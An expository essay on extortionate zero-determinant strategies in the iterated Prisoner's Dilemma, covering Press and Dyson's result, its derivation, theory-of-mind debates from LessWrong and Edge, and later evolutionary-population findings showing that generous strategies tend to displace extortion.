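# Theory of mind, extortion in repeated games, and agents who can read each other's code

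## The games, and what it means to model an opponent

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Its most studied example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can commit to a simple rule of play under which an opponent who only wants to raise his own score does best by giving her the larger share. Six decades of work on the game had missed this. They wrote that only an opponent with a "theory of mind" about her could do better.

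In 2012, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, linked to the paper in a post with the same title and asked whether the result formalised superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's rule of choosing on the assumption that equally rational players in the same position will choose alike. The contributor also asked whether an agent who cannot form a theory of mind about its opponent must accept extortion.

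The question about superrationality came from a passage near the end of the paper, where two players who both know the new strategies agree to hold each other's score at the cooperative level. William Press described this as a treaty in an exchange on the website Edge, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). Each player sets the other's score to the cooperative maximum, and a player whose own score drops may lower the other's by the same amount for the same period. The treaty bears little resemblance to superrationality, because it holds through the threat of punishment over many rounds, while Hofstadter's players face a single round and cannot punish each other. One participant in the LessWrong thread already suspected this mismatch.

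The question about extortion is harder because "theory of mind" can mean several things and because the answer depends on whether the opponent can change her rule.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

Each player either cooperates or defects, without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs most common in the literature, the game looks like this (his payoff first, hers second):

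| | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| **He cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **He defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are conventionally written *T* = 5 for the temptation to defect alone, *R* = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, *P* = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection and *S* = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. If she cooperates, he gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for him either way, and the same is true for her, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing moves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only his own payoffs for this argument to work, and can be ignorant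 of what the other player wants or how she thinks. A conventional score-maximiser therefore has no use for a model of his opponent in the one-shot game.

Repetition changes that, provided the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know that the match ends after round 100, each defects in that round because the other has no later round in which to retaliate. Play in round 99 then cannot influence round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states that mutual defection is the only equilibrium over one round or a known number of rounds, and that cooperative solutions become feasible when the players cannot anticipate the length of the game.

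In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the game a hundred times in succession, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, distinguished finite from indefinite repetition and noted that one can treat the indefinite kind as a game with a fixed chance of ending after each round. He also described a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows. With the payoffs above, always cooperating against this strategy earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *w* ≥ 1/2.

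Press and Dyson work with the limiting case of a match that goes on indefinitely, and measure success by the long-run average score per round. Call the players X ("she" in their paper) and Y ("he"). Four things can happen in a round: both cooperate, only Y defects, only X defects, or both defect. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the long-run fractions of rounds with these outcomes, in that order, the average scores are

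*s*<sub>X</sub> = 3*a* + 0*b* + 5*c* + 1*d*

*s*<sub>Y</sub> = 3*a* + 5*b* + 0*c* + 1*d*

Events that happen only a few times, such as one player taking advantage of the other in the opening round or a brief quarrel, don't affect these averages in the limit. Real matches end, so applying the results to them takes some care.

The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, without ever beating an opponent head to head. A tit-for-tat player defects only after the opponent has defected in the previous round, so at any point the opponent has defected either equally often or once more. A lone defection gives the defector 5 points and the other player none, so the tit-for-tat player is always either level or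 5 points behind. Against someone who always defects, the totals after 100 rounds are 99 and 104, and the averages converge on 1 point each per round. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains that such a strategy could come top by accumulating points in long stretches of mutual cooperation with every opponent who doesn't defect first, while more aggressive entrants win their matches at low scores.

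Tit for tat guarantees that both players get the same average payoff, but not that the payoff is high. Two players who both use it get 3 each per round until one of them defects by accident. They then take turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 each, and another accident can lock them into mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. Tit for tat has also lost its reputation as the best all-round strategy. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found that none consistently did well.

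### The Ultimatum Game

Press and Dyson end their abstract by claiming that, against a player with a theory of mind, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma "is an Ultimatum Game". In that game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. They divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if he refuses.

Suppose the responder cares only about how much money he ends up with. Once the offer is made, refusing ten cents would leave him with nothing, so he accepts any positive amount. The proposer can work this out. The standard prediction, as the game theorist Zamir describes it, is therefore that she should make the smallest possible offer and keep virtually everything. If the responder could convince her that he would refuse anything under 40 cents, he would get 40 cents. But if she offered ten anyway, carrying out the threat would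 cost him ten cents and gain him nothing in that game.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, X makes her proposal by adopting a rule that keeps her gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at a fixed multiple of Y's gain, whatever he does. This is extortion, and the multiple is the extortion factor, χ. Her rule belongs to a family that Press and Dyson call zero-determinant strategies, which force a linear relation between the two players' scores. With χ = 3, Y does best to accept by cooperating in every round. He then averages about 1.91, a gain of 0.91, and she averages about 3.73, a gain of 2.73. If he refuses by defecting in every round, both average 1. His choices raise or lower both scores together, but he cannot change the ratio between the gains.

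The correspondence is not exact, because an Ultimatum Game ends after the responder answers once. In the repeated game, Y can refuse for a while and then give in, and X can watch him refuse and then propose something else. These extra possibilities make theory of mind relevant.

### Three meanings of "modelling the opponent"

Y might know X's present strategy. In the setting that Press and Dyson analyse, this consists of her four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. He can then calculate his best reply exactly. Against an extortionate rule with χ = 3, the best reply is to always cooperate, which earns him 1.91. Perfect knowledge of her present strategy therefore leads him to the outcome that X wanted, and faster than trial and error would.

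A player might instead know how the other one learns, meaning the procedure he uses to revise his strategy as results come in. This knowledge is mainly useful to X. If she knows that Y makes small changes and keeps those that raise his score, she can predict where he will end up and arrange the rewards along the way. Press and Dyson mention an extreme case in which X ties Y's score to some arbitrary feature of his last 1,000 moves, which leads him to develop that feature. Y need not know that she is doing this.

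Press and Dyson say that Y has a theory of mind if he believes that X has a strategy of her own and may change it in response to his. They say explicitly that the details of his theory do not matter, so he need not know her four probabilities or how she revises them. They contrast him with the "evolutionary" player, who adjusts his strategy to raise his score and otherwise gives X no thought. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected on Edge that populations evolve, whereas such an individual only adapts, which makes "adaptive player" the better name.

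The paper is less clear about a player who studies X's probabilities closely but assumes that she will never change them. If the test is whether he thinks she can change them, he has no theory of mind. In the comments on a second LessWrong post, teageegeepea's *"Extortionate" strategy beats tit-for-tat in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), a user called Vaniver explained that a player without a theory of mind asks which play maximises his score given the opponent's probabilities, while a player with one asks how the opponent will change her probabilities once he changes his.

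That second calculation can justify a refusal. Take a match of 1,000 rounds and treat the long-run averages as good approximations. If Y gives in from the start, he collects about 1,909 points. If he defects for *k* rounds, and X then relents and both cooperate to the end, he collects *k* + 3(1,000 − *k*). Refusing earns him more if X relents before about round 545. If she never relents, he ends with 1,000 points, about 909 fewer than if he had given in. The right choice therefore depends on whether his belief about her is true. Press and Dyson acknowledge that if X has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", his resistance is futile. Against an opponent who cannot respond, a player who acts on a theory of mind does worse than an adaptive player who never thinks about her.

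One can also describe all this without mentioning minds. Shulman suggests that a player who "switches strategies" to influence an opponent is really following a single strategy with a very long memory, one that imitates various short-memory rules for a time. Another LessWrong user, Kindly, raised the same point as an objection in the comments under teageegeepea's post. Someone who extorts for 100 moves and then reconsiders is playing a strategy with a 100-move memory, and the proofs about extortion apply only to a rule that a player fixes at the start and never changes. This seems right. If "strategy" means X's entire plan, including every circumstance in which she would back down, then knowing her strategy includes knowing how she would respond to a refusal, and Y needs no separate theory of mind. But Y can observe only a stretch of play, which looks the same whether X will reconsider at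 move 101 or never.

A player can also refuse an unfair split without a theory of mind. Tit for tat keeps the two players' average scores equal, while an extortion strategy with χ = 3 keeps X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at three times Y's. Both conditions hold only if each player averages 1, so the two strategies descend into mutual defection. The tit-for-tat player has then refused X's ultimatum without considering X at all.

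### Commitment, and Chicken

Going to lunch is a form of commitment, which means fixing a strategy so that nothing the opponent does later can change it. The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs are the same four numbers: 5 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 each if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 each for a crash. The two lowest payoffs have changed places from the Prisoner's Dilemma, so there is no longer a dominant move, and each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

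Now suppose one driver removes her steering wheel where the other can see it. She can no longer swerve, so he gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, and he swerves. According to *Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter in an online text on behavioural economics, this works only if the other side can observe the commitment and the commitment is irreversible. A participant in the first LessWrong thread thought that Press and Dyson's extortion was the same manoeuvre, with X committing to a set of probabilities instead of removing a steering wheel.

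In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described the general tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. If he says he will pay no more, the seller won't believe him, because she knows he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so his refusal is sincere. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale, unless she finds the third party and pays a small sum to have the bet cancelled.

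When both sides can commit, the first to do so wins, provided the other side learns of it before committing too. Schelling imagines bargainers who commit by signed letter. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, both are bound to incompatible demands and no sale takes place. The equivalent in Chicken is both drivers throwing out their steering wheels. He adds that a party known to be unreachable may have an advantage, since the other side's commitment cannot deter someone who won't hear of it. X at lunch is in that position. But Schelling's seller has to understand the buyer's commitment before she will yield to it, whereas an adaptive player only has to notice that cooperating gives him a higher payoff than defecting.

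In a program game, each agent is a program that receives the other's source code before it picks a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither side would gain by replacing its own. The code contains the opponent's whole rule, including any provision for backing down later, which a record of past moves cannot supply.

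## The claim that a fixed strategy extorts without modelling anyone

Press and Dyson claim that X can extort Y with four probabilities that she sets before the match and never revises. She needs to know both players' payoffs, because she enforces a relation between their scores, but she doesn't need to know Y's strategy, how much he remembers or how he learns.

In the Edge exchange, Press recalled that the discovery began when his program kept crashing. He was using it to search for pairs of memory-one strategies where either player would lose by switching. It crashed at a different point each time, and all the points lay on a plane. He had written the program on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which is false on the plane. He showed the result to Dyson, who sent back the general derivation a day later.

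### How X forces a relation between the scores

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> be X's probabilities of cooperating after each of the four outcomes (both cooperate, only Y defects, only X defects, both defect), and let *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>4</sub> be Y's, in the same order. If both cooperated in the last round, both cooperate in the next with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub>, only Y defects with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>), and so on. The match is a Markov chain because the probabilities for the next round depend only on the outcome of the last one.

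Write *M* for the four-by-four matrix of these chances. In the long run, the fractions of rounds with each outcome, *v* = (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), stay the same from one round to the next, so *vM* = *v*. Equivalently, *v*(*M* − *I*) = 0, where *I* is the identity matrix. Cramer's rule, a standard method for solving linear equations, then gives the entries of *v* up to a common factor. Take the first three columns of *M* − *I*, leave out one row at a time, and compute the determinant of what remains. The same four determinants appear when one expands a four-by-four determinant along its last column. For any four numbers *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>4</sub>, the sum *af*<sub>1</sub> + *bf*<sub>2</sub> + *cf*<sub>3</sub> + *df*<sub>4</sub> is therefore proportional to a single determinant. Adding its first column to the second and third does not change its value, and leaves this:

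| Last round | First column | Second column | Third column | Fourth column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | *p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> − 1 | *p*<sub>1</sub> − 1 | *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1 | *f*<sub>1</sub> |
| **Only Y defected** | *p*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> | *p*<sub>2</sub> − 1 | *q*<sub>2</sub> | *f*<sub>2</sub> |
| **Only X defected** | *p*<sub>3</sub>*q*<sub>3</sub> | *p*<sub>3</sub> | *q*<sub>3</sub> − 1 | *f*<sub>3</sub> |
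| **Both defected** | *p*<sub>4</sub>*q*<sub>4</sub> | *p*<sub>4</sub> | *q*<sub>4</sub> | *f*<sub>4</sub> |

The second column contains only X's probabilities. Now put a combination of the payoffs in the fourth: α times X's payoff in each outcome, plus β times Y's, plus a constant γ. The determinant is then proportional to α*s*<sub>X</sub> + β*s*<sub>Y</sub> + γ. A determinant with two equal columns is zero, so if X chooses her probabilities to make the second column equal to the fourth, then

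α*s*<sub>X</sub> + β*s*<sub>Y</sub> + γ = 0

whatever Y's probabilities are. This is where the name "zero-determinant" comes from. The only restriction is that X's four numbers must be genuine probabilities, between 0 and 1, which rules out many choices of α, β and γ.

There is a shorter way to see why this works. X cooperates in a fraction *a* + *b* of all rounds. Each time, she does so in response to the previous round, so the same fraction must equal *p*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *p*<sub>2</sub>*b* + *p*<sub>3</sub>*c* + *p*<sub>4</sub>*d*. Subtracting one from the other gives

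(*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1)*a* + (*p*<sub>2</sub> − 1)*b* + *p*<sub>3</sub>*c* + *p*<sub>4</sub>*d* = 0.

The coefficients are the entries in X's column. If she sets them equal to a combination of the payoffs, the same combination of the average scores must be zero, whatever strategy Y plays.

The shorter proof also closes a gap in the original. Kevin O'Bryant, commenting under Shulman's post, noticed that the formula for the scores divides by another determinant, which can be zero. Shulman gave the example of two tit-for-tat players, whose match can settle into cooperation or defection depending on the opening moves. He left open whether some zero-determinant strategy might fail to enforce its relation in such a case. The shorter proof shows that none does, because it counts X's cooperative rounds without dividing and holds for every pattern the match can settle into.

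### Setting the other player's score

The simplest use of the method leaves X's score out of the relation. Suppose she cooperates with probabilities (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Her column is then (−0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Y's payoffs in the four outcomes are 3, 5, 0 and 1, and each entry is 0.2 minus a tenth of the corresponding payoff. So 0.2 − 0.1*s*<sub>Y</sub> = 0, and Y's average payoff is exactly 2.

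If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of rounds, and Y gets 3 in each of those and nothing in the rest. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of rounds, and Y gets 5 in each of those and 1 in the rest. Y averages 2 in both cases. X averages 3.67 in the first and 0.75 in the second, but Y has no reason of his own to prefer either. Such strategies are called equalizers. They crashed Press's program, and they also make the treaty between two informed players possible. Sigmund and Nowak pointed out on Edge that they had already published on equalizers in 1997, and that the new discovery was the much larger family to which equalizers belong.

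X can set Y's average score anywhere from 1 to 3, but she cannot set her own. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) gives a general test that explains the difference. To hold the average of some quantity at a target, X needs one way of playing a round that keeps the quantity at or above the target whatever Y does, and another that keeps it at or below. Y gets at least 3 when X cooperates and at most 1 when she defects, so she can steer his average to any target between the two. Her own payoff is 3 or 0 when she cooperates and 5 or 1 when she defects. Defecting therefore guarantees her at least 1, cooperating guarantees her at most 3, and randomising between them improves neither guarantee. To pass the test, a target for her own score would have to be both 1 or less and 3 or more, which is impossible.

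### Extortion with a factor of 3

For extortion, X wants *s*<sub>X</sub> − 1 = χ(*s*<sub>Y</sub> − 1). With χ = 3, she subtracts three times Y's gain above 1 from her own gain above 1 in each outcome:

- both cooperate: 2 − 3 × 2 = −4
- only Y defects: −1 − 3 × 4 = −13
- only X defects: 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7
- both defect: 0 − 3 × 0 = 0

She then multiplies these numbers by a small positive factor φ so that they yield valid probabilities. Any φ up to 1/13 works. Press and Dyson take the midpoint, 1/26, which gives the column (−2/13, −1/2, 7/26, 0) and the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). X cooperates about 85% of the time after mutual cooperation, half the time after Y has exploited her, about 27% of the time after she has exploited him, and never after mutual defection.

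Suppose Y cooperates in every round. X switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13, or 4/26, and back again with probability 7/26. In the long run the two kinds of switch must be equally frequent, so she defects in 4/11 of rounds and cooperates in 7/11. Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or 1.91. X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or 3.73. Y's gain is therefore 10/11 and X's is 30/11. A different φ would multiply both switching probabilities by the same factor, which would change how often X switches but not either player's average.

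If Y always defects, X sooner or later defects too. She never cooperates after mutual defection, so both then get 1 in every remaining round. Other ways of playing put him somewhere in between:

| How Y plays | X's average | Y's average | X's gain | Y's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates every third round | 2.12 | 1.37 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
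| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |

No reply earns Y more than the last one. Three times X's payoff in a round plus twice Y's is 15 whenever Y cooperates, and either 10 or 5 when he defects, so on average 3*s*<sub>X</sub> + 2*s*<sub>Y</sub> cannot exceed 15. X's strategy makes *s*<sub>X</sub> equal to 3*s*<sub>Y</sub> − 2, so 11*s*<sub>Y</sub> ≤ 21, with equality only if the fraction of rounds in which Y defects is zero. As long as X keeps to her strategy, no opponent can average more than 21/11 per round, with or without a theory of mind.

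### Why an adaptive player gives in

Cooperation is Y's best reply, but he may have to find it by trial and error. Suppose he always defects, then cooperates for a single round before going back to defecting. He gets 0 in that round instead of 1. X cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and each time she cooperates, she does so again with probability 1/2. On average, she cooperates in 7/13 of a round while he defects, and each full round of this gives him 4 points more than mutual defection. He therefore expects to gain 28/13 points after losing 1, a net gain of about 1.15. X's expected net gain is three times as large. Y thus has a reason to cooperate a little more often, even though he knows nothing about her rule.

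Press and Dyson tested this numerically with χ = 5. Y changed his four probabilities in small steps, each of which raised his score. They showed ten runs, which differed in how easily he could change each probability relative to the others. In all ten, Y ended with 1.59, the most he could get against that strategy, while X got 3.94. The same happened in many more runs that they did not show, but they had no proof that it always would.

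*Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) reports that Chen and Zinger later supplied a proof. If Y's score keeps rising until no small change can raise it further, the players end at the payoffs of full cooperation, whatever path Y takes. The theorem requires *S* + *T* to lie between 2*P* and 2*R*, which holds for the usual payoffs because 5 lies between 2 and 6. X can therefore predict where Y will end up without knowing which adjustments Y finds easy or what order he makes them in.

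The condition matters, though, because if the payoff for mutual defection were more than 2.5 instead of 1, Y's first attempts at cooperation would lower his score by more than X's response raised it. A player who changed strategy only when his score went up would then not change. Mirani and McAvoy found cases outside Chen and Zinger's range in which Y stops at a strategy that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. This can happen even within the range when X uses a memory-one strategy that is not zero-determinant. Random errors, either in Y's learning or in the players' moves, made getting stuck this way less of a problem.

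*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends the proof to matches in which later rounds count for less. The opening move then affects the score, so Y has a fifth probability to adjust, that of cooperating in the first round. Increasing it can lower his score at first, but it raises his score once he has increased the other four probabilities as far as they will go, so he still ends up cooperating.

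### Why a longer memory does not free Y

X's strategy depends only on the previous round. Press and Dyson proved that Y cannot get around it by remembering more rounds, even the last thousand. Against any given short-memory strategy of X's, every longer-memory strategy of Y's produces the same average scores as some strategy Y could play with no more memory than X uses.

The player in the table who cooperates every third round has to remember two rounds, while X responds only to the latest one. He cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection, but defects if he cooperated in the first of the two rounds and the second was mutual defection. To work out the scores, we need to know only how often he cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Against the χ = 3 strategy, he never cooperates after a round in which he cooperated, cooperates a third of the time after exploiting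 X, and cooperates about 55% of the time after mutual defection. A player who chose his moves at random with those frequencies would also average 1.37, and X would still average 2.12.

Changing strategy every round to keep the match from settling into its long-run pattern does not help Y either. A second proof shows that playing this way is equivalent to a fixed memory-one strategy. According to Press, the economist Drew Fudenberg found the result about memory unsurprising. In a repeated game nothing physical carries over between rounds, so a player has a reason to take the past into account only if his opponent does.

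The theorem only compares average scores against one particular strategy of X's, and the short-memory substitute for Y's long-memory strategy depends on X's strategy. If X had used other probabilities, the figure of 55% would have been different. So when Y has several opponents, a long memory can let it behave like one short-memory player against one opponent and like a different one against the next, which no single memory-one strategy could do.

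The theorem also does not cover an X who reconsiders her strategy. As the LessWrong user Kindly pointed out, she is then playing a strategy with a longer memory, and a long memory may help Y against her.

Dimou and McAvoy asked whether X could enforce more if she remembered more, and proved that she could not in any two-player game with a finite number of moves. If she can enforce a relation between the players' expected payoffs with any strategy, however complex, she can also enforce it with one that depends only on Y's latest move and the probabilities with which she chose her own. This differs slightly from a memory-one strategy, which depends on the move she actually made rather than on those probabilities. The result covers the straight-line relations that Press and Dyson studied, as well as relations that no weighted sum of the two scores can express.

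### How long the match has to be

Press and Dyson's relation is exact only for matches that never end. If X uses the χ = 3 strategy above in a match with a fixed number of rounds, her expected gain per round differs from three times Y's by at most 26 divided by the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the difference is at most 0.026 points.

If the length of the match is uncertain, however, X can make the relation exact in expectation by adjusting her probabilities to the chance of another round. Dimou and McAvoy derive the lowest chance for which this is possible. With the usual payoffs, this chance is (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1). For χ = 3 it is 9/13, which corresponds to an average match of 3.25 rounds. In that case, X defects in the first round. After that, she always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates with probability 7/9 after exploiting Y, and otherwise defects. If Y always cooperates,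 the expected payoffs are again in the ratio 41 to 21.

A larger extortion factor requires a shorter match. A factor of 2 requires an average of 4.5 rounds and a factor of 5 about 2.6, while an even split (χ = 1) requires a match that never ends. The tit-for-tat player of the previous section, for example, can be 5 points behind when play stops, with no way to make up the loss. An extortionate player begins by defecting and can then let Y recover as much or as little as her factor prescribes. The factor holds only in expectation, so a single match of three or four rounds can turn out very differently, and Y would have to play many matches before he could learn anything from his average score.

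### Going to lunch

If Y merely adapts, X has nothing to do once she has chosen her probabilities. Press and Dyson say that she should go to lunch and leave the strategy running, since his efforts to improve his score will raise hers. If she thinks he has a theory of mind, they advise her to stay and watch for signs that he is refusing. She then faces the same choice as a proposer in the Ultimatum Game whose offer has been refused. She can hold out or lower χ, perhaps all the way to 1.

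How much it costs each of them when Y refuses depends on how much she has asked for:

| χ | X's average if Y accepts | Y's average if he accepts | What refusal costs X | What refusal costs Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.94 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 3.13 | 0.31 |

As χ grows, X's score approaches 4.33 and Y's approaches 1, at which point Y has no reason to cooperate. Y also loses less by refusing, and X loses more. When χ is 10, a Y who refuses loses 0.31 points a round, while X loses 3.13. Similarly, in the Ultimatum Game, the responder loses least by rejecting the lowest offers.

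This advice gives X a use for a theory of mind as well. Her strategy needs no model of Y while it runs, but she has to judge what kind of player he is to decide whether she can leave. If she stays, she weakens her position by giving Y's refusal a chance of succeeding. Press and Dyson treat a Y without a theory of mind and an X who has left as equivalent, although in the first case Y doesn't consider that X might change her strategy and in the second she won't change it.

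Shulman makes the related point that an extortionate strategy is attractive only if one expects the opponent to change his play in response. Against someone who always cooperates, X gets 3.73 by extorting with χ = 3 and 5 by defecting. Against tit for tat, she gets 1 by extorting and 3 by cooperating. Extortion does better than these alternatives when it leads a player who would otherwise defect to cooperate. X doesn't need a detailed model of Y, but she is relying on him to adapt, and if he doesn't, she may do worse than she would with a much simpler strategy.

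Shulman wrote his post out of annoyance with the more excited readings of the paper. William Poundstone, who had written a popular book on the Prisoner's Dilemma, summed it up on Edge as showing that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Shulman replied that the extortionate strategies succeed at finishing ahead of a single opponent, which tit for tat was never meant to do. They can take advantage of some players that tit for tat cannot, but so can a player who always defects. Two extortioners who meet get 1 each, for the same reason that an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player do. This low score is a serious handicap for any strategy that spreads by being copied. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that in evolving populations extortionate strategies give way to less coercive ones.

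## The claim that extortion fails in populations and against people

Press and Dyson's theorems concern one extortioner and one opponent. Evolutionary game theorists study what happens to a strategy when players copy whoever does well, or when successful players leave more offspring. In their comment on Press and Dyson, Sigmund and Nowak pointed out that players using a successful strategy become more common and so meet each other more often. If two of them each guarantee themselves twice the other's gain, both gain nothing. They concluded that a strategy can survive becoming common only if it guarantees the other player as much as oneself, as tit for tat does.

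If two players both use the χ = 3 strategy, each player's strategy makes their own gain above 1 three times the other's. Each gain must then be nine times itself, so both gains are zero and both players average 1.

A player who always cooperates would get 1.91 from each of these extortioners, who get only 1 from each other, so cooperators can spread among them. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it does better against itself than any newcomer does against it. If the two do equally well, the strategy must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze show in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that no strategy with a finite extortion factor passes this test.

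The cooperators do not take over, because an extortioner gets 3.73 against a cooperator, while another cooperator would get 3. With a factor of 3, the two types do equally well when four ninths of the population are extortioners, and everyone then averages about 2.5. In *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) found the same kind of coexistence in the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means paying a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. They also found that it doesn't last once other strategies appear. In the example here, a newcomer who always defects would average 3.2, compared with 2.5 for everyone else.

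### Winning matches and scoring points

The table shows how the χ = 3 strategy does against six opponents, and how each opponent does against a copy of itself, if nobody makes mistakes. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1.

| Opponent | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average | Average when two such opponents meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another extortioner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
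| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit for tat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3.00 |
| Generous, with a factor of 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 |

The extortioner never finishes behind. But only unconditional cooperators give her more than they give each other.

Generous strategies are also zero-determinant strategies, but their baseline is the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 instead of the mutual-defection payoff of 1. With a factor of 3, the generous player falls short of 3 by three times as much as her opponent does. Both get 3 if the opponent always cooperates, but if he always defects, he gets 2.23 and she gets 0.69. A generous player can never finish ahead, but she sometimes cooperates after a defection, so two generous players can return to mutual cooperation after a mistake.

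Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered extortionate and generous strategies in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. The extortionate Extort-2 won many matches but scored low, while the generous ZDGTFT-2 won few and scored high. Dyson, replying to them in the Edge exchange on Press and Dyson, was struck by this contrast. He remained sceptical that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a good model of how cooperation evolved.

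Stewart and Plotkin then turned from tournaments to evolving populations. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), they found that generous strategies replace extortionate ones in large populations and go on to dominate. Lee, Harper and Fryer simulated this contest in *The Art of War* (2014). They placed a single generous player among 99 extortioners, with a 5% chance of error in each move, and let players imitate those who scored better. The generous strategy took over in about 28% of runs, compared with the 1% expected if it had no advantage. When they placed a single extortioner among 99 generous players, the extortionate strategy never took over in at least 10,000 runs.

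Stewart and Plotkin argue that no newcomer can displace generous strategies, but their argument assumes weak selection, meaning that differences in score only slightly affect who copies whom. Lee and colleagues add that the argument assumes players cannot tell what kind of opponent they face.

### Small populations and slow ones

Extortion can survive in a very small population. Suppose one player among *M* abandons extortion for a strategy that gains *g* from each extortioner. She gains (*M* − 1)*g* in total, while each extortioner gains χ*g* from her and nothing from the others. She is therefore ahead if *M* − 1 > χ. With χ = 3, she is ahead in a population of five or more and behind in a population of three. Hilbe and colleagues derive the same threshold for win-stay, lose-shift. When they let players adopt any memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortioners only in very small populations,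 where lowering a rival's score helps almost as much as raising one's own.

In larger populations, extortioners can help cooperation get started. Among players who always defect, a win-stay, lose-shift player alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5. The defectors get 1 from each other, so win-stay, lose-shift cannot spread. An extortioner also gets 1 from defectors, so extortion can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can spread once enough players extort, because it gets 1.45 from each extortioner while extortioners get 1 from each other. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, adding extortioners to a population of defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players led to much more cooperation, though adding tit for tat worked slightly better.

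Extortioners in the same population also don't play each other if each game pairs players from two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, or animals and the microbes that live inside them. Their success is still usually brief. Once the other side always cooperates, always defecting scores higher than extorting, and after enough extortioners switch to defecting, the other side stops cooperating.

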